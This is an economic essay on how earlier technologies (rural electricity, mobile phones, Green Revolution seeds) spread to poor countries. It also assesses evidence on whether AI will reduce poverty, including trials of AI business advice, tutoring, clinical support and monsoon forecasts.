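Professional rules often protect both the public and the people who already do the job, so arguing about motives rarely helps. It is more useful to ask what people would do without the new technology, and whether any evidence would be enough to change the rule. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as examples of people defending the status quo for its own sake, which is true of some of the resistance.

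In most American states, only lawyers may give legal advice. This protects clients from wrong answers they can't recognise. In 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether its product was as good as a human lawyer. But the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got too little legal help, or none, with 92% of their serious civil problems. A tenant facing eviction often has to choose between software and no advice. Completely banning software from giving legal advice does little for that tenant and mainly protects lawyers from competition. Requiring companies to test their products and pay for harmful mistakes would protect the tenant better.

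Self-driving cars need the consent of people who will never ride in them. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless journeys with human driving in the same cities, and found 79% fewer crashes causing injury. This is the company's own figure, but it is large enough that a ban probably leads to more deaths where the cars already drive well. Regulators still need the power to stop a particular company. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had withheld information about the crash. In 2025 some Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car, with support from a union that represents drivers. The rule would apply however safe the cars were, and would remove most of the saving from not employing a driver.

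Governments decide whether to use AI to help people claim benefits, but every successful claim costs them money. Policy in Practice, a British consultancy, estimated in 2025 that people in Britain miss out on about £24 billion a year in benefits and other support. AI could help them find out what they are owed and fill in the forms, but governments have a stronger financial incentive to automate the search for overpayments. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this from 2015, using simple averages of people's income rather than AI. It demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people without legal authority. Government lawyers had warned at the start that the method might need a change in the law, and the public would have been much better off if officials had listened. The same caution would make less sense for software that only tells people what they can claim, because a caseworker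 can still correct a mistake before any money is paid.

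## How earlier technologies reached poor and remote places

A technology can be common in the offices and hospitals of rich countries for decades before it reaches a village in Malawi. Economists can test the reach condition against two centuries of data on how earlier technologies spread.

### Measuring the wait

Few countries recorded when someone first used a tractor or a telephone there, so economists have to infer the date. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries.

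Their method relies on the fact that use of a new technology usually grows very fast at first and then slows down. A simplified version of the growth curve is:

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and a, b and c are constants. So t − τ − D is the number of years the country has had the technology. If c is 1, the last part of the formula adds growth of about 20% a year when the technology has been there for 5 years, but only 2% after 50 years. Researchers can therefore estimate when the technology arrived from how quickly growth is slowing. Suppose growth in telephone use in some country was slowing in 1930 as it usually does ten years after arrival. The telephone would then have arrived in 1920, and since Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, the adoption lag would be 44 years.

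Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. In an earlier draft (2008), they noted that lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries they studied, so the acceleration began long before computers or modern globalisation.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since added mobile networks and clean energy to the technologies studied. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* estimates an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The last column of the table shows how intensively the average country in their sample uses each technology, with rich countries set at 100%.

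| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The individual figures are rough. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their estimates because they were too imprecise or implied that a country had a technology well before anyone invented it. But the fall in adoption lags is so large that better data would probably not reverse it.

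### Arrival and use

A country with one telephone in the capital has adopted the telephone, but most of its people still can't make a call. Economists therefore also measure intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has it, adjusted for the size of its economy. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk, but the gap in intensity of use has widened.

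One study compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. Based on its trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 reached the rest of the world about 42 years after it reached the West, and one invented in 1983 only about 3 years after. But the rest of the world used the 1820 technology 55% as intensively as the West did, and the 1983 technology only about 24% as intensively.

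Late arrival and unequal use of technology matter a great deal for incomes. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an increase by a factor of 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their adoption trends into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual increase. In the model, late arrival explained about half of the divergence during the 19th century, and unequal use explained most of it after that. When they kept intensity of use at its early level, the model's income ratio was almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

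Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poorer countries use new technologies less. Bad roads, expensive credit or weak courts might hold back both technology and income, in which case supplying more machines would do little to close the income gap. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that much the same countries lead and trail from one technology to the next.

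Mobile networks look like an exception, at least in coverage. Fink and colleagues find that the intensity gap has been closing for technologies invented since 1990, and they see this as evidence that poor countries can leapfrog older infrastructure. The only technologies that recent in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G, for which they count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people without a phone. For mobile phones and the internet, where the data come closer to measuring use, the average country is still at less than half the level of rich countries.

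### Three technologies compared

The averages don't show what made a technology spread. The table compares three well-studied cases.

| Case | Who paid | What else people needed | How long it took | Who waited longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity on American farms | Farmers, through cooperatives with cheap federal loans | Wiring and appliances | About 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of farms | Isolated farms and tenants |
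| Mobile phones in Africa | Customers and private operators | Licences for new operators, masts and somewhere to charge | 9 years for coverage to go from 11% to 60% of people | People in thinly populated areas or too poor to buy a handset |
| The Green Revolution | Foundations and aid agencies for the research, farmers for the inputs | Fertiliser and often irrigation | About 12 years to reach two-thirds of South Asia's wheat land | Growers of millet, sorghum and root crops, many of them in Africa |

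### Electricity on American farms

By the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private utilities served few farms because a mile of rural line reached so few customers. If a mile of line cost $1,500, each customer's share was $30 in a town with 50 homes to the mile, but $500 on a country road with three farms to the mile. A typical farm family earned around $1,000 a year. Utilities often asked farmers to pay for the line in advance, and most couldn't afford to.

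President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. Officials expected utilities to borrow the money, but few were interested. Farmers instead formed cooperatives, which borrowed the money, built the lines and bought power wholesale. Simpler designs brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. At that price, three farms sharing a mile of line owed about $333 each, or about $1.60 a month over 25 years at 3% interest.

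Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback, in *Flip the Switch* (2015), found that the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years, and that the loans raised crop output and productivity. Cooperatives repaid nearly all the money, so the programme cost taxpayers fairly little. Farms had always been able to pay for electricity over time, but they couldn't pay the full cost upfront.

Most American farms would probably have got electricity without the federal rural electrification programme, because the share with power had already risen from about 3% in 1925. But it would have taken longer, and the most isolated farms might have waited decades. Even the cooperatives started with roads that had enough customers per mile, and tenants often depended on a landlord to wire the house.

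### Mobile phones in Africa

In the early 1990s most African telephone companies were state monopolies, and they had built fewer than three landlines for every 100 people. Governments then began to license private mobile operators. Uganda licensed the South African company MTN in 1998, and by the end of 1999 the country had more mobile phones than landlines. *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Jenny Aker and Isaac Mbiti, 2010) reports that mobile subscriptions in Africa rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008.

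Ethiopia shows how much the licences mattered. It kept its state telecoms monopoly until the 2020s, and in 2010 it had about 8 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, compared with about 60 in neighbouring Kenya. Phones spread by default once governments opened the market. Opening it was a deliberate decision, but it cost governments little, and many earned money by selling the licences.

Mobile networks also avoid the cost of running a line to each house, which kept power lines away from American farms. Suppose a rural mast costs $100,000 and lasts ten years. If 2,000 people within range spend $2 a month each, the operator takes in $48,000 a year. Customers could buy a used handset and prepay for calls in very small amounts, so operators didn't need to send bills or check credit.

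The best-known study of the gains, Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), followed fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile coverage spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before they had phones, nearly all of them sold their catch at their home beach. When too many boats came in, they threw fish away while buyers a few miles along the coast went without. With phones, they could call several markets from the sea and sail to the one offering the best price. They began selling about a third of their fish at other markets, and waste fell from 5–8% of the catch to almost nothing. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less.

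Coverage reached different parts of the coast at different times, and the improvements followed each time, so phones very likely caused them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Jensen's study, among others, to argue that technology can help poor people without many of the difficulties that come with aid. But fishing was an unusually good case, because fish rot within hours and a boat can easily go to another beach. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten (2012) gave farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra free text messages with crop prices and weather forecasts, and found no significant effect on the prices the farmers received. Information helps less when people can do little with it, for example because they have already promised the crop to a lender.

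Phones have also left many people out. According to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa lived beyond the reach of mobile internet in 2023, and another 60% lived within reach but didn't use it. Many governments tax operators and put the money into funds for rural masts, but this form of coordination has a poor record. When GSMA surveyed 64 of these funds in 2013, they held about $11 billion in unspent money.

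### The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution brought high-yielding crop varieties to poor countries from the 1960s onwards. The new wheat and rice plants were short and stiff, so they put more energy into grain and could carry a heavy crop without falling over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser.

No company would have earned much by breeding new crop varieties for poor farmers. A farmer who bought the seed once could save some of the harvest, plant it again and give some to the neighbours. This let the varieties spread quickly and cheaply, but a breeder could charge for them only once. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several governments' aid agencies therefore funded international research centres, starting with one for rice in the Philippines in 1960. They wanted to prevent famine, and the United States also feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism.

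The centres worked on a scale that poor countries had never managed alone. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) notes that India's entire rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses between varieties each year around 1960, while the centre in the Philippines averaged over 2,500 in its early years. The centres gave away the results, and by the late 1970s the new wheats covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

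Companies in the United States had a good reason to sell hybrid maize, because it loses much of its advantage when farmers replant seed from their harvest, so they buy new seed every year. Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that hybrids went from 10% to 90% of Iowa's maize land in about four years. But seed companies went to the most profitable areas first, and suitable hybrids reached Alabama roughly a decade after Iowa.

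Africa benefited late from the Green Revolution, partly because of what its farmers grew. Breeders in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the new research centres could start from excellent plants. They had much less to build on for crops that mattered little in rich countries. High-yielding varieties of sorghum and millet mostly arrived only in the 1980s, and those of most root crops, such as cassava, came even later. Much of Africa also had little irrigation, and the early gains were greatest on irrigated land.

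Gollin and colleagues estimate the Green Revolution's effects by comparing crops before and after their first high-yielding varieties became available, and then comparing countries that grew different crops. They find that the new varieties raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per head in those countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, with a total loss by then of about $83 trillion.

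The income estimates are much less certain than the yield estimate, because countries that grew a lot of rice and wheat may have prospered for other reasons. Gollin also served on a panel that assessed the impact of this research for CGIAR, the network that now runs the centres. But even if the $83 trillion estimate is a hundred times too high, the remaining $830 billion is far more than the roughly $50 billion CGIAR would spend over 50 years at its recent budget of nearly $1 billion a year.

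### When a connection costs more than it is worth

Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) tested whether governments should connect poor rural populations to the grid, as the American example might suggest. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* covers 150 communities in western Kenya where the government had already installed transformers, but about 95% of nearby households had no connection. The economists and Kenya's rural electrification agency offered some of these households a discount on connecting, chosen at random for each community. Households had eight weeks to pay.

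| Price of a connection | Share of households that bought one |
|---|---|
| $398 (the normal price) | 1% |
| $284 | 7% |
| $171 | 24% |
| Free | Nearly all |

From these choices, Lee and colleagues estimate that the average household valued a connection at $147. Supplying one cost $739, even if a whole community was connected at once. If the estimate is right, most families would have preferred $150 in cash to a connection.

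Poor families may value something highly and still be unable to raise $171 in eight weeks. When asked about a hypothetical offer at that price, 58% of households said they would accept it, but only 27% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. The answers given without a deadline imply an average value of about $447, which is still well below the cost.

The results for connected households also suggest that credit was not the main problem. About 16 and 32 months after connection, Lee and colleagues found no clear improvement in their assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, though people reported being somewhat more satisfied with life. Newly connected homes used about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 190 in Nairobi, because most had few appliances. A loan on the terms American farmers got would have turned the $739 into payments of about $3.50 a month, but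 a connection reduced the average household's kerosene spending by only about $1 a month.

Bad management made the connections worse value for money. Households waited an average of 188 days for power. Nearly a fifth of the transformers had at least one long blackout, and these lasted four months on average. Contractors put up 21% fewer poles than the plans called for. Lee and colleagues calculate that if Kenya solved these problems, eased access to credit and had 30 years of steady income growth, connecting everyone would produce a net gain of $83 per household. Rural electrification may therefore have been premature in these communities and could be worthwhile later. The study didn't cover factories or towns, where electricity may be worth far more, and benefits such as better-educated children could take longer than 32 months to appear.

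The same households had been willing to buy mobile phones. In the follow-up surveys, 85% of those that had received no discount on a grid connection owned a phone, while only 12% were connected to the grid.

### AI on a phone

Phones were cheap for each user, needed no cable to the house and benefited their owners almost immediately. A rural grid connection in Kenya was expensive, depended on poles, transformers and appliances, and brought little gain in the first few years. High-yielding seeds were cheap and brought a gain within a season, though they needed fertiliser and often water. The seeds also show that a technology can spread well without help and still need public money to be developed. Four cases can't establish a rule, but a low price, little need for new infrastructure and a quick private gain seem to predict reasonably well which technologies will spread without help.

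For now, anyone with a smartphone can use a basic chatbot for free, and no one has to visit the user's home to install it. But unlike a seed, a chatbot costs its supplier money every time someone uses it. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce and a person asks ten questions a day, the company spends $3.65 a year on that person. It may earn less than that from advertising to someone very poor, and could respond by limiting free use or offering a weaker model. Answers also cost more in some languages because the same text takes more tokens. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that one language could need up to 15 times as many tokens as another, though newer models have reduced the difference.

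AI runs on existing networks and phones, and it spread abroad quickly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch, but only about 25% a month later. But most AI products need a smartphone and a data connection, while the phones that spread through Africa in the 2000s only had to make calls and send texts. GSMA estimates that the cheapest internet-enabled phone costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about a month's income. Developers can partly avoid the need for smartphones and data by offering AI through ordinary voice calls, which would also help people who can't read.

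How quickly people benefit from AI depends on what they use it for. A trader who needs a letter translated benefits within a minute. A mother who learns that her child probably has malaria still needs a clinic with the right drug in stock, and a farmer who gets good advice about fertiliser still has to afford the fertiliser. Bad advice is harder to detect in some uses than in others. The fishermen in Jensen's study found out the same day whether a price was real, but a farmer may not discover until the harvest that a chatbot was wrong, and may even then attribute a poor crop to the weather.

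AI will therefore probably reach poor countries much sooner than electricity did, but people there may still use it far less than people in rich countries. Counting the people who could open a chatbot would hide that gap, just as 4G coverage figures hide gaps in internet use. It would be more useful to measure how often people use AI for something that matters to them, and whether they can act on the answer.

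## Poverty reduction in low-income countries

AI can reach a country quickly and still leave most of its people poor. In Amodei's dream scenario, which he says won't happen by default, developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, made with help from "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from the natural spread of technologies AI helped develop. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years, and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

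### What 20% a year would mean

The table starts from Amodei's figure of $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa. In the last three rows, the population grows by 2.5% a year, roughly its recent pace.

| Growth of the economy | Income per person after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year, constant population | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% a year | $2,800 | $4,100 |
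| 4% a year, roughly the recent rate | $2,200 | $2,300 |

China's income per person is about $13,000. At 20% annual growth, the region would get close to that only after ten years, and only if the 20% were growth in income per person. Getting there in five years would take growth of about 45% a year. The claim about American incomes is even weaker. A country growing at 20% a year would need to start at about $12,100 per person to reach Amodei's American figure of $75,000 in ten years. China could do that, but India, which would start at about $2,700, would reach only $17,000.

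Exchange rates make the target somewhat easier to reach than these calculations suggest. Prices in a fast-growing country tend to rise towards those in rich countries, so incomes measured in dollars grow faster than output. China's output per person grew by about 10% a year between 2000 and 2010, but its income per person in current dollars grew by almost 17% a year, from about $960 to $4,550.

Even so, no large economy has come near 20% real growth for a decade. The precedent Amodei cites is growth of about 10% in several East Asian economies in the late 20th century. The Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of policymakers and economists, counted only 13 economies between 1950 and 2008 that had sustained 7% growth for at least 25 years, and Botswana was the only one in Africa. The Center for Global Development also notes, in its scenarios for the world economy to 2050, that growth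 rates show considerable regression to the mean, so very fast growth tends to fade.

Economic growth reduces poverty only if poor people's incomes grow too. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew by more than 20% a year on average for about a decade after the country began producing large amounts of oil in the 1990s. Yet in a 2006 survey about three-quarters of its people were still below the national poverty line, because a small elite controlled the oil money.

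If they do, growth much slower than Amodei's target would still do a lot of good. About one in ten people live on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Someone on $2 a day would reach $3 in just over two years if their income grew by 20% a year, in six years at 7%, and in about 20 years at 2%.

### How AI could raise or lower poor people's incomes

| Effect of AI | Example | What drives it |
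|---|---|---|
| Better advice and services | A nurse checks a diagnosis | Markets for general chatbots, but mostly donors and governments for services adapted to poor countries |
| Cheaper goods | A solar pump costs half as much | Mostly markets, once someone has developed the product |
| More capable government | A tax office finds unpaid bills | Governments |
| New exports | A small firm in Nairobi sells design work abroad | Mostly markets, where power, internet and payment systems work |
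| Lost outsourcing work | A bank replaces a foreign call centre with software | Markets |
| Less value in cheap labour | A clothing company moves sewing to robots near its customers | Markets |

The two harmful effects could come sooner than most of the helpful ones. A bank in London can cancel a contract with a call centre abroad without anyone there doing anything, whereas a clinic that wants to use AI well needs electricity, a computer, drugs to prescribe and staff who trust the software. Cheaper goods are the main exception, since ordinary shops and traders can sell them, as they sold mobile phones across Africa.

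### Outsourcing and factory jobs

Poor countries have relatively few jobs that AI could soon take over. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (IANS, 2026) cites World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in rich ones. So for every job at risk, about 3.6 could benefit in poorer countries, compared with about 1.3 in rich ones.

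These averages are less reassuring for a country like the Philippines, which has a large industry doing office work for foreigners. In 2024 its call centres and similar services employed about 1.8 million people and earned about $38 billion, about 8% of national income. In a study published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced workers gained the most. But if each worker can handle 15% more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer workers. Software that handles the whole call could eliminate far more jobs.

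The poorest countries have few such jobs now, and automation could make it harder for them to create more. South Korea, Taiwan and China grew quickly by selling goods made with cheap labour. Suppose sewing a shirt takes half an hour. The labour costs $10 in a country where workers earn $20 an hour and 50 cents where they earn $1, so moving the work to the lower-wage country saves $9.50 a shirt. If a machine cuts the time to three minutes in both places, moving the work saves only 95 cents, which may not cover shipping and delays.

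The evidence is mixed on whether automation is already reducing manufacturing employment in poorer countries. The economist Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that manufacturing employment in recently industrialising countries was peaking at much lower incomes than it had in Europe, well before generative AI. Marius Faber found in 2020 that the spread of robots in the United States had reduced employment in Mexico, mostly in export industries. But Erhan Artuc and colleagues found that rich-country industries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries, probably because they expanded and needed more parts and materials.

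Amodei cites export-led growth as one of the policies that made East Asia rich, but he also concedes that automation could make development harder for countries that haven't yet industrialised, which complicates his scenario. An AI finance minister might have to find a strategy that no country has tried.

### Who uses AI now

These are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people in each country who use generative AI. The first two columns come from the *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the last from *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

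| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but it has hardly changed in relative terms, because use grew by about 20% in the North over the whole period and 18% in the South. Factors other than income also affect use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the United States at 31.3%, behind Hungary and 19 other countries. Microsoft also thinks better performance in Asian languages helped speed up adoption in Asia.

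The figures for the South are a poor guide to the poorest countries because they include much richer countries, such as the Gulf states. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Even if half of the internet users in low-income countries had tried AI, they would make up fewer than 12% of the population.

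Microsoft also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses AI all day. Measures of how much people use AI show a larger gap. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in a country with 1% higher income per person typically used Claude about 0.7% more. If that held across the 37-to-1 income gap between the United States and sub-Saharan Africa, Americans would use Claude about 13 times as much per person.

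AI could make poor countries richer and still widen the gap between them and rich countries. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, which have fewer jobs that AI can improve and are less prepared to use it. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report on Asia published the same year, gave a similar warning.

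### Four projects in poor communities

Four projects give a better idea of what happens when people in poorer countries do get AI.

| Project | Who ran it | Who paid | People involved | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice in Kenya, 2023 | University researchers | Universities and philanthropic funds | 640 business owners | Trials of similar tools in Tanzania and Uganda |
| Tutoring in Nigeria, 2024 | World Bank staff and nine public schools | Mastercard Foundation | 1,328 students | Expansion would need computers, reliable power and trained teachers |
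| Clinic software in Kenya, 2025 | Penda Health, a private clinic network, and researchers | Gates Foundation | 9,691 patients | Donors are paying for wider use in Africa |
| Monsoon forecasts in India, 2025 | India's agriculture ministry | The ministry and its partners | 38 million farmers | Four times as many farmers as in the 2024 pilot |

### Business advice in Kenya

Researchers gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model instructed to act as a local business adviser. The other half received an online training guide. The owners ran businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, and 80% had never used generative AI, according to the researchers' account in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

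On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference to sales or profits. But the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers, but acted on different parts of them. The weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements, which could hurt them. For example, if a shop buys items for 80 cents each and cuts its price from $1 to 90 cents, it has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. Stronger owners tended to choose ideas that suited their business. One car wash, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

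The size of the difference is uncertain. An earlier draft by Delecourt, Holtz, Koning and colleagues put the gap between stronger and weaker owners at 0.27 standard deviations, while the final version puts it at just over 0.20. GPT-4 is also far behind today's models, which might prompt the owner for a shop's costs before suggesting a price cut. But the result fits with the Philippine study. AI helped the weakest workers most when they had a narrow task and could use its answer almost unchanged, whereas running a business requires judging which answer to use.

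The International Growth Centre (2024) reports that pre-AI business training by text message in Kenya did little for small firms' longer-run results, and that researchers had been too optimistic about it. Two newer trials may show whether better tools help. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a trial in Tanzania that is due to end on 31 December 2026, and *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (AEA RCT Registry) describes one with entrepreneurs in Kampala.

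### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested AI tutoring in English at nine public secondary schools in Benin City. Students, typically 15 years old, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them an opening prompt, kept them on task and warned them that the chatbot could be wrong.

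Students who won a place by lottery scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. This is more than twice the gain in the typical education trial in poorer countries, which raises test scores by about 0.10 standard deviations. The lottery winners also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions.

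The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI, because students in the comparison group had no extra lessons. Eighteen hours of supervised English practice might have helped even with ordinary textbooks. Only 64% of students offered a place and 50% of the comparison group took the final test, although the gain held up in the researchers' statistical checks for dropout. Without one large girls' school, the gain in overall scores, which included questions about AI and computers, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

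De Simone and colleagues calculate that the six weeks were worth 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling. This estimate reflects how little students learn in a normal year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, but this assumes that students would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

The programme helped better-off students more, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. It also had to use schools with computer labs, and even there power cuts and lost connections interrupted the sessions. Using phones might avoid some of these problems. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which students used an AI maths tutor through a messaging app for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations. They also cite a Turkish study in which students who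 relied on AI for answers could learn less.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, patients at a local clinic often see not a doctor but a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma. Penda Health built a tool called AI Consult that reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study with OpenAI, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

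Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave it to about half of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that hadn't gone away, within 14 days. The failure rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

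The tool clearly improved the notes. Independent doctors were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. It is hard to tell whether this helped patients because few in either group had bad outcomes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Penda regularly audits its clinicians, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

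A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it completely in only 20% of cases and rejected it in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Getting clinicians to act on good warnings may therefore matter as much as improving the model.

The AI cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A clinic with 15,000 visits a year would pay about $600 to run the model. Penda could probably afford that without help, but other clinics need much more than the model. So far, donors are paying for most of the growth. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have promised $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic, to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates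 Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). In August 2026, the Gates Foundation also gave $3.7 million to an African health charity to support AI tools in Kenyan primary care (Gates Foundation, 2026, *AMREF Health Africa*).

### Monsoon forecasts in India

A farmer who plants just before a long dry spell can lose the seed and have to buy more. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to 38 million farmers predicting when the rainy season would reach them. The forecasts arrived up to four weeks in advance and correctly predicted the start of an unusual season, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

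The ministry worked with Development Innovation Lab India, a research group, and used open-source AI models (AgriTimes, *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*, 2026). One was Google's NeuralGCM (Graham and Hoyer, *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, 2025), which combines atmospheric physics with machine learning. Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers (Precision Development, 2025).

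A forecast like this is close to a public good, since anyone who pays for it can share it with neighbours. Private companies therefore have little reason to serve very poor farmers, but a government can do so cheaply. At a fifth of a cent per text message, sending five messages to each of 38 million farmers would cost about $380,000.

The forecasts also spread much faster than the other three projects. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 9.45 million farmers received them in a 2024 pilot. In a survey, 90% of farmers said the forecasts were useful for planting decisions, but this doesn't show that they earned more. An experiment by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages in the state of Telangana provides better evidence, though it used an earlier kind of monsoon forecast. Farmers who learned that the rains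 would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops.

India already had a ministry that could reach millions of farmers by phone. Many African countries have weaker weather services and fewer records to test a forecast against. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who works in Chicago on the forecasts, says in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that much more is possible in other regions, but that checking the models and sending out forecasts on a large scale will take time and money.

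### Growth policy and state capacity

Even very successful projects of this kind would supply only a little of the growth Amodei hopes for. If AI advice raised the income of every business in Africa by 15%, the most that the Kenyan trial suggests for stronger firms, the gain would equal only nine months of growth at 20% a year.

Many development economists care more about how a country is governed than about which technologies its people can use. China took its first big step out of poverty by changing its rules from 1978 to let families farm their own plots and keep much of what they grew, instead of working on collective farms. The economist Justin Lin estimated that this change explained almost half of a 42% rise in crop output by 1984.

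Amodei accepts that policy matters this much, which is why he expects AI economic advisers to supply half of the growth. But governments often fail to act on good advice they already have. Economists told Nigeria for decades to end its petrol subsidy, which cost the government about $10 billion in 2022 and helped car owners more than the poor. When the government tried to end it in 2012, protests and strikes forced a partial reversal, and the government didn't seriously try again until 2023. A smarter adviser might have designed a better way to compensate people, but politicians would still have had to risk protests.

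AI may do more for state capacity, a government's ability to do its everyday work. In one Ghanaian municipality, James Dzansi and colleagues gave some tax collectors tablets that helped them find properties. Those collectors delivered 27% more bills and collected 103% more money than collectors without tablets. The tablets used ordinary software, so AI might do even better. A corrupt government could also use AI to take more from people and give them nothing in return.

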